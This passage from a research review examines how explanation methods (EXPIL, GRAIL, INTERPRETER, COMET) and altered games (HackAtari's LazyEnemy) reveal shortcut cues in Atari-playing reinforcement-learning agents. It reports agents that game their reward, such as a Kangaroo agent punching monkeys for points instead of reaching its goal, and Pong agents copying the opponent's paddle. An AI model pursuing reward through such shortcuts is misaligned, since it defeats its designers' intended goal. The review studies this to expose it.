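A single narrow range is rarely true, so it usually has high sufficiency and low necessity. EXPIL therefore joins ranges of the same measurement with "or", which raises the necessity, and then removes the least helpful ranges until the sufficiency is high enough. For jumping in Getout, it learned, without being given the limits, a predicate that is true when the enemy's distance from the player is between 4% and 8% of the maximum. Sha and colleagues interpret this range as a safe distance for jumping.

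The jump rules combine this predicate with others. One rule also requires the enemy and the door to lie in the same direction, between 184 and 188 degrees, so it uses a composite feature made of one distance and two directions. Because the player moves mostly left and right, these conditions probably mean that the enemy is close by, on the way to the door.

EXPIL could also express the shortcut in Pong. In the invented moment of play, the opponent's paddle is 124 pixels to the left of the agent's and 22 pixels higher, or about 10 degrees above the horizontal. At the same horizontal distance, a vertical gap of 8 pixels, the cutoff in the SCoBots tree, corresponds to just under 4 degrees. By joining the ranges above 4 degrees, EXPIL could form a predicate very close to the tree's condition. But it could not form one about speed or delay, because its recordings contain only where the objects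 are and whether they exist at that moment.

Sha and colleagues tested the method in three small games. In Loot the player collects keys and opens the matching locks, and in Threefish it eats smaller fish and avoids a bigger one. The comparison included NUDGE, an earlier logic-based system, which played without its usual hand-written predicates.

| Game | EXPIL | Neural agent | NUDGE | Human | Rules in EXPIL's policy |
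|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | 13.7 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Loot | 4.3 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 5.7 | 101 |
| Threefish | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 59 |

Sha and colleagues say EXPIL outperforms purely neural agents, but in Loot the neural agent scored slightly higher. The invented predicates clearly helped compared with having no suitable predicates. A person can read each rule, although 101 rules are a lot to keep in mind. When several rules apply at once, the choice between them depends on learned weights, and the researchers acknowledge that these weights do not explain why the agent prefers one rule to another.

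The paper reports scores and sensible rules, but no shortcut that people had overlooked. The two scores could not distinguish a shortcut from a good reason, because they measure how closely a statement matches the agent's recorded actions, and a statement about either can match equally well.

### What "left of" means in different games

A relation on the list can also be missing in effect if its definition does not suit the game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the rule that an agent should go right if it is left of an object it wants to reach.

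In Kangaroo, "left of ladder" has to mean "to the left of the ladder and on the same platform", because the player cannot reach a ladder on another platform by walking right. In Seaquest, the player has to rescue divers and can move freely through the water, so "left of diver" only has to compare horizontal positions. In Skiing, the player has to pass between two flags, and "left of flags" means to the left of the midpoint between them.

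In an earlier system called BlendRL, experts wrote a separate definition for each game. GRAIL replaces each definition with a small neural network that learns from play. Its inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and the other object, divided by the width $W$ and height $H$ of the screen:

$$v\!\left(\frac{x_{\text{player}} - x_{\text{object}}}{W},\; \frac{y_{\text{player}} - y_{\text{object}}}{H}\right) \in [0,1]$$

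An output near 1 means the relation holds, and an output near 0 means it does not. On a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, a player 80 pixels to the left of a ladder and at the same height gives inputs of −0.5 and 0, and the output should be close to 1. If the ladder is one floor (48 pixels) higher, the inputs are −0.5 and 0.23, and the output should be close to 0. For a diver in Seaquest, the same inputs should give an output close to 1.

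Reward alone may not teach the network the intended meaning, so Shindo and colleagues use a language model for guidance. The model, either Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o, writes a general definition of each relation as a short computer program. During training, GRAIL compares the learned relation with this program at 49 by 49 evenly spaced positions and adds a penalty for any disagreement:

$$L = L_{\text{play}} + \left(1 - \gamma\,\frac{t}{T}\right) c\, L_{\text{align}}$$

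Here $L_{\text{play}}$ is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent plays better, and $L_{\text{align}}$ measures the disagreement. The number $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty shrinks to zero by the end of training, so the agent can adapt the definition to the game.

The researchers first trained the relations in simplified games without enemies. The average scores show how much the source of the definitions mattered:

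| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, guided by Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| GRAIL, guided by GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |

In Kangaroo, the language models' definitions and reward together almost matched the expert, but neither was enough alone. This is also relevant to the proposal to let a language model supply relations for SCoBots, because language models wrote both the rules and the first definitions here, and most of those definitions worked poorly until the agent adjusted them.

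Each learned relation has only two inputs, so the researchers could map where the player has to be for the relation to hold. In Kangaroo, the maps have horizontal bands along the platforms. In Skiing, the area for "left of flag" extends diagonally above the flag, because a skier has to start steering before reaching the flag. The rule is still "go right if left of the flag", so a reader needs the map to see what the agent has learned.

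This kind of map would be impractical if the relation needed more inputs. Adding the two components of an object's velocity would turn the 2,401 grid positions into about 5.8 million combinations, too many to draw in a single picture. GRAIL also cannot add a relation that no rule mentions. People or language models have to supply the relation names and rules, and training can change only what the names stand for.

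### When the rules are no longer in control

In the complete games, Shindo and colleagues kept the learned relations fixed and added a neural policy that takes pixels as input. A separate module sets how much control the neural policy and the rules each have. With Claude's guidance, the Kangaroo agent earned 8,155 points on average, but it reached the young kangaroo only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL, which uses expert definitions.

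Rößler (2025) explains the difference in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on the same method. The agent walked to the far right of the screen, waited for monkeys to climb down from the floor above, and punched them for points. It did this even though training gave 20 points for reaching the young kangaroo and only 1 for any other success. The rule-based policy had almost no influence, so its readable rules explained little of what the agent did.

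The module also learned its own version of "close to a monkey". The expert's definition required the player and the monkey to be on the same floor, but the learned one also included monkeys one floor higher, which are about to come down. The map of this relation is therefore a clue to the agent's strategy, and it is the closest GRAIL comes to exposing a shortcut. But Delfosse and colleagues had already found agents that punched monkeys instead of finishing the level, so the learned relation only adds a detail about how this agent did it.

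In Seaquest, only the GRAIL agents ever rescued all six divers, which they did about once per game. Shindo and colleagues credit the learned relations. Rößler considers the rule-based policy's contribution rather insignificant, because the neural policy made most of the decisions in Seaquest too. His explanation seems more convincing, since it takes into account how little control the rules had.

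### A familiar name for a different relation

The most serious objection to learned relations is that a predicate with a human-readable name can track something other than the relation it is named after. The predicate's name comes from the rule, but its network learns whatever helps the agent earn reward. Rößler shows how this can happen even when the agent does well.

Consider the rule "climb if the player is on a ladder". Kangaroo has three ladders, and the rule applies if the player is on any of them:

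$$v(\text{climb}) = v(\text{ladder}_1) \lor v(\text{ladder}_2) \lor v(\text{ladder}_3),$$

where $\lor$ is a version of "or" that works with numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the player is on the third ladder. In pixels, the player's horizontal and vertical offsets from the three ladders are

$$(0, 100), \quad (100, 50), \quad (0, 0).$$

If climbing leads to a reward, training should make climbing more likely in this situation, which it can do by raising the network's output for any of the three offsets. Only (0, 0) means that the player is on a ladder, but the reward doesn't indicate this, so the network may instead learn that the player is "on" a ladder 100 pixels higher up. Once this mistake starts, it tends to grow, because training mostly adjusts the output for whichever ladder already has the highest one.

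Other situations can remove the ambiguity. If the agent finds that climbing is wrong in one place with a ladder at offset (0, 100) and in another with a ladder at (100, 50), only (0, 0) is left as an explanation. But the ladders in Kangaroo never move, and the player can stand in only a limited number of places, so the agent may not meet enough different arrangements.

To test this, Rößler trained three Kangaroo agents without the language model's definitions. None of them learned the relations correctly. Their versions of "on ladder" were closer to "on the ladder two floors above" or "on the ladder one floor above on the opposite side". All three agents still reached the young kangaroo from the upper floor or, in one case, from the middle floor. Someone who checked only whether the agents could reach the goal from those floors would have missed these errors. So would someone who read only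 the rules, because the rules made it look as if the agent was recognising ladders.

These relations are themselves shortcuts. A fixed distance from another ladder is a reliable cue only when the player starts on a familiar floor. An ordinary-looking word in the learned vocabulary can therefore stand for a relational shortcut.

The same experiment went much better in Seaquest, where the learned relations were mostly the intended ones even without guidance. Rößler suggests that this is because the player moves freely and the number of divers changes, which gives the agent more varied situations. This is plausible, but Seaquest and Kangaroo differ in many other ways. Moving the ladders from one Kangaroo game to the next would test the explanation more directly.

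A predicate can also encode a preference in addition to the position it names. In one version of the Seaquest agent, "left of diver" had lower values overall than "right of diver", so the agent tended to go for the diver on the left when the player was between two. Rößler thinks this helped the agent collect divers faster, but is not sure whether the agent learned it for that reason or inherited it from Claude's definition.

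INSIGHT's coordinates have a version of this problem, because training adjusts the network that predicts them. In Pong, the object coordinates used in the equations were off by an average of 1.3% of the screen's width or height. In Freeway, they were off by an average of 14.8%, although the agent scored well. An equation that appears to depend on a particular car's position may therefore depend on a number that only roughly follows it.

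### How much a second opinion helps

The best reply to this objection is to give the network the language model's definition, under which "on a ladder" does not include ladders two floors away. This worked in Kangaroo when the penalty had the right strength. With $c = 0.1$ or less, Rößler still found misplaced relations. With $c = 1$ and no reduction over time, the agent copied Claude's definition too closely to adapt it to the game. A value of 0.3 worked best, and gradually reducing the penalty made the exact value less important.

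This is only a partial answer. Shindo and colleagues also show examples in which "left of ladder" refers to a ladder on another platform and "on ladder" responds mainly to the top of the screen. They say such errors typically occur when the penalty is too weak, but still consider the problem an open challenge. A wrong definition from the language model could also mislead the agent early in training.

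Disagreement with Claude's definitions is not a reliable warning of errors either. In Kangaroo, the agents reached their goal more often as their relations moved away from those definitions. Some of that movement was an improvement, such as learning where each platform begins and ends, but a simple measure of disagreement cannot distinguish this from learning to respond to the wrong ladder. Someone has to look at the maps, which is how the researchers found the errors.

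A model can also learn the meaning of a relation from labelled examples. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) extends concept bottlenecks from single objects to relations. The model treats each statement about particular objects as a node in a network, and links one or more statements to the statement they help predict. For example, "the player is left of ladder 2" and "the player is on the same platform as ladder 2" could together help predict "the player can walk to ladder 2".

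Labeling each statement would remove the doubt about which ladder a relation refers to. The reward in a game does not provide such labels, so people would have to add them, and they could label only relations they had already thought of. Labeling would therefore be a good way to keep a name accurate, but it would be unlikely to reveal an unexpected cue.

### Features without names

A different approach is to start from what the network has already computed and look for names afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the original one, which are the numbers inside it at a given moment, from a small set of active features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) writes this as

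$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is zero most of the time, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The study applies the method to models of chess and Othello, at a layer where simple probes could already recognise many properties of the board. This makes board games a good place to try the method, because researchers know some of the features that it ought to find.

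*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules, a puzzle in which the player has to work out an unstated rule. It trains the autoencoder with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{h} - h\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|z\|_1 + \alpha\,\|\hat{\ell} - \ell\|_2^2.$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the agent's activations $h$, and the second keeps most of the features $z$ at or near zero. The third trains the features to predict $\ell$, the agent's scores for its possible actions. Without the third term, the autoencoder could use many of its features for details that have little to do with the agent's choices.

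This approach does not require a list of relations or even objects. If a Pong network calculates the gap between the paddles, an autoencoder could in principle represent that gap as a separate feature. But researchers would have to change that feature inside the network to check whether the agent uses it, as Nanda and colleagues did with the discs in Othello.

They would also have to decide what to call the feature, usually by looking at the moments when it is active and finding what those moments have in common. For the gap in Pong, the agent's paddle would be lower than the opponent's at those moments, but in nearly all of them it would also be lower than the ball.

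## When two cues nearly always agree, which one does the explanation name?

The SCoBots tree for Pong compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, by some of the same researchers, describes a tree, also distilled from a Pong network, that relied mainly on the distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. Both trees could have used either distance. Each description may be right about its own tree, but the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at nearly the same height, so it is hard to tell whether either tree shows what its network relied on.

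### How INTERPRETER turns a network into a program

The second tree comes from a method called INTERPRETER, which produces short Python programs. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to play the game. For the Atari games, the researchers used PPO for 20 million steps.
2. Remove values that never change from the object list, such as the horizontal position of each paddle.
3. Add the differences between pairs of the remaining values.
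4. Fit trees to the network's actions in repeated rounds, as VIPER does, with ten rounds of 10,000 moments each.
5. Rewrite the tree that plays best as a series of if-else statements.

Nobody chooses which differences to include, so the list contains the gap between the paddles but also odd entries such as the ball's horizontal position minus its vertical position. For PPO networks, the method normally leaves out VIPER's extra weight on serious mistakes. In Atari Pong, trees of the same size did about equally well with and without this weighting, although Bastani and colleagues had found a clear benefit in their own version of the game.

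The method gives the network object lists to label, so the network seems to have learned from object lists instead of pixels. If so, the two studies imitated different kinds of network, because the SCoBots network received ready-made distances while this one had to compute them from positions.

### The Pong program

The researchers calculated how much each input mattered in programs with 16 nodes. In Pong, the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball came out on top. They also printed a Pong program, which has six if-statements. Its positions are normalised, so they are not in pixels, but the program can be put in words:

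| Agent's paddle | Ball | Further condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the ball | Close to the opponent's side | None | Up |
| Far above the ball | Elsewhere | Paddle is very far above the ball | Down |
| Far above the ball | Elsewhere | Paddle is not that far above | Stay |
| Anywhere else | Roughly the left half | Opponent's paddle is high | Down |
| Anywhere else | Roughly the left half | Opponent's paddle is low | Up |
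| Anywhere else | Roughly the right half | Paddle is not clearly above the ball, and the ball is not too low for its horizontal position | Up |
| Anywhere else | Roughly the right half | Otherwise | Stay |

Three of the six if-statements use the distance to the ball, and one uses the opponent's height. The researchers treat the last of these as an example of the misalignment that Delfosse and colleagues had found. They changed only that line, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and avoided the drop in score that the original showed when the opponent stood still after its shots.

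So the two studies only partly conflict. This program mostly follows the ball, but its one test of the opponent was enough to cause problems.

However, the program does not copy the opponent, because it moves down when the opponent's paddle is high. It also uses the opponent's height only while the ball is in the left half of the screen, far from the agent. Perhaps the agent's paddle position matters little at that stage, or the agent is preparing for the ball to cross the screen. The paper does not discuss the direction of movement. Both explanations include the opponent, but they describe different uses of it.

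### Four policies for the same game

The researchers also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies, each produced by a different method. All four policies include the opponent:

| Method | How the Pong policy uses the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|
| INSIGHT | Its height in recent frames appears in weighted sums, generally with larger weights than the ball's height |
| SCoBots (as a set of rules) | Many conditions involve its distance or trajectory relative to the ball or the agent's paddle |
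| NUDGE | A rule for moving up when its projected height is above the agent's paddle has weight 0.25, while similar rules for the ball have weights 0.38 and 0.42 |
| INTERPRETER | One if-statement out of six tests its height |

This makes it less likely that the opponent appeared in the original SCoBots tree by accident. But its importance varies greatly, and nothing in the policies explains why.

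Participants gave INTERPRETER's program the highest rating for trust, which the questionnaire defined as being able to check that the agent chooses the correct action for the correct reasons. The program they saw still contained the test of the opponent's height, and the ratings do not show that anyone noticed the problem. Participants were told that they did not need to read the policies carefully, so the ratings probably reflect how easy the program looked to check.

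### Why the two trees might differ

Much of the disagreement may arise because the two studies reported different things. Delfosse and colleagues showed the path through their SCoBots tree at one moment of play, and four of the path's six conditions were about the ball. INTERPRETER's importance scores summarise a whole program. If someone calculated the same scores for the SCoBots tree, the distance to the ball might come first there too.

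The networks may also have learned different policies. Training involves chance, so two networks that score equally well can depend on the two cues to different degrees. The inputs could also have influenced which cue each network relied on, since a network that receives the gap between the paddles as a number can use it immediately.

The trees also use different sets of features. SCoBots offers velocities, midpoints and straight-line distances, while INTERPRETER offers only single values and differences. This could affect which tests are useful together, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because both sets include the two vertical distances.

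It is also possible that the networks were similar and the tree-building algorithm selected differently between two cues that worked almost equally well. INTERPRETER builds its trees with CART, which never revises an earlier test. Once a tree has tested the ball's height, testing the opponent's height adds very little, and vice versa. The usual importance score for such a tree credits a feature only for the tests that use it, so the cue CART selects can get nearly all the credit even if the other would have worked almost as well.

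Distilling the same network many times from different samples of play could separate these explanations. If some trees tested the ball and others tested the opponent, the choice would reveal little about the network. If every tree tested the same object, the difference between the studies would more likely come from the networks or the inputs. The INTERPRETER researchers repeated their distillations three to five times, but they used the repeats to compare scores.

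### How close the two cues are

The correlation between the two heights was 0.996. This sounds as if nothing is left over, but the spread of the differences is larger than the number suggests. If we predict the ball's height from the opponent's with a straight line, the remaining error has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 0.09$$

times the standard deviation of the ball's height, or about 9%. To turn this into pixels, suppose that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in its 156-pixel vertical range. Its standard deviation is then $156/\sqrt{12} \approx 45$ pixels, and the error is about 4 pixels.

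If an agent centred its 16-pixel paddle on the predicted height, the paddle would extend 8 pixels, or two standard deviations, above and below that height. If the errors were normally distributed, the ball would be within reach about 95% of the time, even without counting the ball's size.

This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from random play and the ball is not equally likely to be at every height. The errors are also largest on steep shots, when the lagging opponent is furthest from the ball, and a trained agent plays more of these shots than a random one. However, the INTERPRETER paper gives the correlation as 99.9%, which would reduce the error to about 2 pixels.

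The same numbers show how seldom a test of one cue would give a different answer from a test of the other. The SCoBots path checked whether the opponent's paddle was more than 8 pixels above the agent's. Suppose another tree checked whether the ball was more than 8 pixels above it. The tests disagree only when the 8-pixel cutoff falls between the two gaps, which happens with a probability of roughly

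$$P(\text{disagree}) \approx f(8)\cdot \mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the difference between the ball's height and the opponent's. Its average size is about 3.2 pixels if it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The factor $f(8)$ is the probability density of the gap at the cutoff of 8 pixels. If the agent's paddle could be anywhere on the screen, independently of the ball, the tests would disagree in about 2% of moments. They would disagree in about 7% if the agent's distance from the ball had a standard deviation of 16 pixels.

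By the last round, INTERPRETER has collected 100,000 moments, and 2% of these is 2,000. That would be enough for CART to find the right cue if the network followed a single cutoff exactly. But networks seldom do, and a program with 16 nodes can only approximate them. The program will disagree with the network in many moments for other reasons, and CART may choose whichever cue reduces those errors, even if the network uses the other one.

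### Why more ordinary games may not help

A network does not have to use only one of the two cues. Suppose it aims its paddle at a mixture of both heights:

$$y_{\text{target}} = \lambda\, y_{\text{opponent}} + (1-\lambda)\, y_{\text{ball}} = y_{\text{ball}} + \lambda\,(y_{\text{opponent}} - y_{\text{ball}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the agent follows the ball, and with $\lambda = 1$ it copies the opponent. In ordinary play the difference in brackets is only about 4 pixels, so the agent aims at almost the same place even at these two extremes. Once the opponent stops following the ball, the two settings can make the agent aim at opposite ends of the screen.

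Researchers could try to estimate $\lambda$ from recorded games with a regression. When two inputs have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.996^2} \approx 125.$$

They would need about 125 times as many moments as if the ball and the opponent moved independently. That may be practical in a video game, where recording more play is easy.

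Even a large sample does not solve the problem if another input accounts for the remaining difference. The object list also includes the ball's previous position. In the invented moment of play from earlier sections, the ball is at height 100 and was at 98 one step before, and the opponent's paddle is now at 98. If the opponent always lags by exactly one step, its height always equals the ball's previous height. A network that uses the opponent's height would choose the same action at every moment as one that uses the ball's previous height, so no recording of ordinary play, however long, could distinguish them.

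The real delay may vary, and then the match would not be exact. But the researcher would be relying on a few unusual moments, such as steep shots and bounces, and assuming that the network behaves the same way the rest of the time.

### What a matching tree says about the network

The procedures that build these trees use only moments from normal play, in which the opponent follows the ball whether the network or the tree is playing. A tree can therefore agree with its network in nearly every recorded moment and still disagree as soon as the opponent behaves differently.

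Suppose a network places its paddle by copying the opponent's position, but the tree distilled from it uses the ball's position. The ball is heading for height 130. In ordinary Pong, the opponent would be at about 128 when the ball arrives, so both the network and the tree would return it. If the opponent stopped at 98, the network would stop there too and miss, while the tree would move to 130 and return the ball. Someone who read only the tree would wrongly conclude that the network follows the ball. Conversely, a network that follows the ball could produce a tree that uses the opponent's position and so seems to contain a shortcut.

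INTERPRETER's edit shows that this can happen with real programs. The original and edited programs scored about the same in ordinary Pong but behaved differently when the opponent stood still. If both had been candidate explanations of one network, their scores in ordinary Pong would not have helped anyone choose between them. The edit repaired only the program and left the network that supplied the training labels unchanged. The experiment does not show which cue that network used.

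The SCoBots tree only suggested what to look for in deep agents, because the network that Delfosse and colleagues distilled into it received the gap between the paddles as an input. A deep agent has to find the paddles in the pixels and may use the opponent in another way.

### What a causal model of the game adds

Even an accurate description of a policy covers only how the agent turns observations into actions, not the rule that makes the opponent follow the ball. The SCoBots rules in the user study contain conditions on the distance between the opponent and the ball, but readers cannot learn from a cutoff that this distance is nearly always small, or why.

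A causal model of the game supplies this missing part by describing how each object's position depends on the others and on the agent's action. In Pong, the ball's height affects the opponent's movement, but the agent returns the ball if its own paddle is in the right place, whatever the opponent's height. A reader with both this model and the SCoBots tree could see that the agent was using a cue that works only while the opponent follows the ball.

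In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to extract causal world models automatically. They point out that describing a game as objects leaves the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle in place. Their method, COMET, analyzes a recording of the console's memory. It first finds which memory values determine what appears on the screen, for example that the ball's vertical position is a certain value minus 14. It then searches for an equation that updates each of these values, and does the same for any new values those equations contain. Finally, a language model (GPT-4o) labels the values, for instance as the ball's vertical speed.

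The search for equations uses symbolic regression, which tries many formulas and favours those that are both accurate and simple. Dillies and colleagues applied COMET to one game each of Pong and Freeway, played by a person for about 8,000 steps. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, COMET correctly found that some cars move only every third or fourth frame and that the game uses counters to time them. A list of current positions cannot express this kind of timing rule.

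In Pong, COMET found the ball's horizontal and vertical speed but got the opponent's movement wrong. The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball, so the paddle goes down when the ball is below it. COMET's formula instead has the paddle moving at the ball's vertical speed. This is nearly always true, because a paddle that keeps up with the ball has to move as fast as the ball does. The formula is also simpler, so the regression selected it.

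In the invented moment, the opponent's paddle is at 98, and the ball is at 100 and moving down by two pixels per step. Both rules predict that the paddle will move down. If someone moves the ball to 60 without changing its speed, the simple rule still predicts that the paddle will move down, but the real opponent would move up.

The correlation behind the shortcut therefore misled a method intended to expose misleading correlations. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. In its system, a language model writes down the rules of an unfamiliar game and turns them into code, which is accepted only if it reproduces everything observed so far. If every wall seen so far stands in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both pass this test. A controller built on one of the system's game models won all three evaluated Pong games 21–0, but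 this does not show that every rule in the model is right.

Zhao and colleagues also prefer short rules, but acknowledge that this does not remove the uncertainty. Relying on a single model can lead the agent away from evidence that would prove the model wrong. In one version of their system, the agent alternates among several models that fit the same observations. For Pong, this would mean keeping both explanations of the opponent's movement until something happens that only one of them predicts.

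Dillies and colleagues suggest two ways to correct COMET's mistake. The first is to let a language model choose the more sensible rule. This might well work for Pong, since descriptions of the game are common, but it would replace evidence from the game with general knowledge and may be less reliable for an unfamiliar game. The second is to change the ball's speed in memory and check whether the rule for the opponent's position changes directly. The researchers made some such changes by hand to check their models, such as setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero, but had not yet built them into COMET.

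Data can also include interventions from the start. *CITRIS* (2022) introduced Interventional Pong, a dataset in which a program repeatedly picks one of five factors, such as the position of a paddle or the ball, and intervenes on it. The researchers wrote the game, so they know its true causal graph and can compare it with what a learning method recovers.

COMET needs access to the game's memory, which is unavailable in most real settings, and Dillies and colleagues tested it on only two games. On a conference poster for the project, Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues state that agents with causal world models take the right actions for the right reasons. They did not test this claim in the paper, because they did not train an agent on the extracted models.

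Agents that learn their own model of a game do not necessarily learn an accurate one. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five such agents, all of which played Pong about as well as their original papers had reported. The researchers froze each agent's model and had a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside it, with the model generating each new frame from the policy's action. They found a gap between how well the agents played and how well their models simulated Pong.

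## How can a suspected relational cue be tested by changing the game?

Recordings of ordinary Pong can hardly show whether an agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, because the two are nearly always at the same height. A researcher can change the game to put them at different heights and see which one the agent follows.

### Overwriting the console's memory

Atari games have no openly available source code, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes them while they run. It writes new values into the console's memory, using earlier work, OCAtari, that identified what many of the 128 bytes represent. In Freeway, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and bytes 33 to 43 control their movement. Setting the colour bytes to 0 turns every car black, and giving all the movement bytes the same value makes the cars drive in line. The 2024 release had 50 such variations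 for 16 games.

Finding the right byte can take trial and error. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both byte 21 and byte 50. Writing to byte 21 moves the paddle, but writing to byte 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step without using it.

LazyEnemy needs a little more than a fixed value, since the opponent has to stand still only some of the time. At every step, the program does the following:

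1. Compare the ball's current position with its previous one to see which way it is going.
2. If it is going towards the agent, overwrite the opponent's height with the height it had when it hit the ball.
3. Otherwise leave the memory alone, so that the opponent moves as usual.

In the invented example from earlier sections, the ball is at height 100, is moving right and down by (4, 2) pixels per step, and will arrive at height 130. If it has not bounced, it left the opponent's side 16 steps ago at a height of about 68. In ordinary Pong, the opponent has since followed the ball down to 98. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is still at 68, so an agent that copies the opponent's height would wait about 60 pixels from where the ball arrives.

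As a control, Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on LazyEnemy from the start. These agents averaged 18.1 in LazyEnemy, while agents trained with PPO on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in Pong and −12.6 in LazyEnemy. The altered game is therefore no harder to learn, and the ordinary agents failed because of what they had learned in ordinary Pong.

The same control gives a different result in Kangaroo. When the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, the PPO agents' score fell from 1,838 to 0, but agents trained without those dangers also scored 0. Removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, the agents' usual source of reward, so the zero score is poor evidence about which cues the agents use.

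### Six algorithms and fifteen groups of players

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends these tests to 17 games and six training algorithms: PPO, DQN, three variants of DQN (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The researchers trained the agents only on the original games, then tested them on both versions. They ran 30 games per configuration with three random seeds and reported the interquartile mean, the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the scores.

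Most of the changes were meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. To check this, the researchers recruited people online for 15 of the games. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes, with a bonus for high scores. The paper gives three different figures for the number of participants (128, 134 and 160), all of which work out to only about ten people per game.

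Three of the games show the pattern. In the altered Freeway, the cars stand still. In the altered Frostbite, where the player must jump across rows of ice floes, the floes are lined up.

| Player | Pong | LazyEnemy | Freeway | Stopped cars | Frostbite | Aligned floes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 | 5,431 | 198 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 | 5,165 | 22 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 | 6,198 | 0 |
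| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0.4 | 8,349 | 28 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 | 301 | 9 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 | 281 | 0 |
| People | −15 | −12 | 18 | 36 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 | 0 | 0.5 | 71 | 8 |

In LazyEnemy, scores collapsed for agents trained with five of the six algorithms. The score for IMPALA's agents fell only from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. IMPALA's agents also had no trouble with the stopped cars, so they may have learned different cues from the other agents in these two games, but they failed in Frostbite like the rest. The study does not establish the reason for this pattern.

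The human players were poor at Pong. They averaged −12 in LazyEnemy, only slightly better than the scores to which most of the agents fell. But unlike those agents, they did no worse when the opponent became lazier.

Stopping the cars in Freeway changes both their movement and their position relative to the chicken. A second variation, which leaves the stationary cars at the edge of the screen, helps to separate the two effects. In this variation, C51 scored 34, PPO 39 and M-DQN 40, all higher than in the original game. The lack of movement alone therefore does not make these agents fail, and where the cars stand must matter too. IMPALA's agents showed the reverse pattern, scoring 35 in the main version and 11 when the cars stood at the edge.

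In Space Invaders, the researchers moved the shields by either one position or three. The DQN agents' score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 with the smaller shift and to 475 with the larger one. The PPO agents' score hardly changed with the smaller shift and fell by about 18% with the larger one. When the score falls further as the shields move further, as it did for DQN, this suggests that the agent depends on where the shields are. But we can't tell from the score whether the agent compares the shields' position with its own, with the invaders' or with the edges of the screen.

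### Agents with object lists

The researchers gave the same tests to PPO agents with object-centric inputs. Four types received simplified pictures that mark where the objects are. A fifth received a list of object values, called a semantic vector, and the sixth were SCoBots. Their Pong scores differ far more in the altered game than in the original:

| Input | Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 18 | −15 |
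| Object masks | 18 | 12 |
| Binary masks | 19 | 12 |
| Class masks | 19 | 3 |
| Object planes | 19 | 17 |
| Semantic vector | 19 | −20 |
| SCoBots | 16 | 17 |

The SCoBots' scores did not fall at all, possibly because these were guided SCoBots, for which people had removed the opponent from the object list. Neither the table of scores nor its caption shows whether this was done. The table labels the models only "ScoBots", and the caption lists them only as taken from earlier work or newly trained. (The paper prints the range around their LazyEnemy score as 15 to −19, presumably a slip for 15 to 19.)

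Their scores in other games do not show which inputs these agents had either. In Seaquest they averaged 293, far below both the guided and the unguided agents in the original SCoBots paper. Until someone establishes this, their LazyEnemy score should not count as evidence that a list of relations protects against the shortcut. The unguided agents in the original paper had the full list and still fell to the level of random play when the opponent became invisible.

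Giving an agent a list of objects does not necessarily stop it from relying on a shortcut. The semantic-vector agents, which received such a list, played ordinary Pong as well as any other type but did no better than random play in LazyEnemy. The agents with object planes also used PPO, yet kept nearly all of their score. PPO can therefore learn to rely on the opponent or not, depending on how the input presents the objects, or perhaps on chance differences between training runs.

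Across all the games in the comparison, SCoBots' performance dropped the least. The paper reports a 20% drop, which apparently means 0.2 points on a scale where random play is 0 and the human reference is 1, since the poster for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* shows a drop of 0.2. The deep agents dropped by between 0.5 and 1.4 points, and the other object-centric agents on the poster by 0.6 or 0.7. SCoBots also started with lower scores in many games, so their scores had less room to fall.

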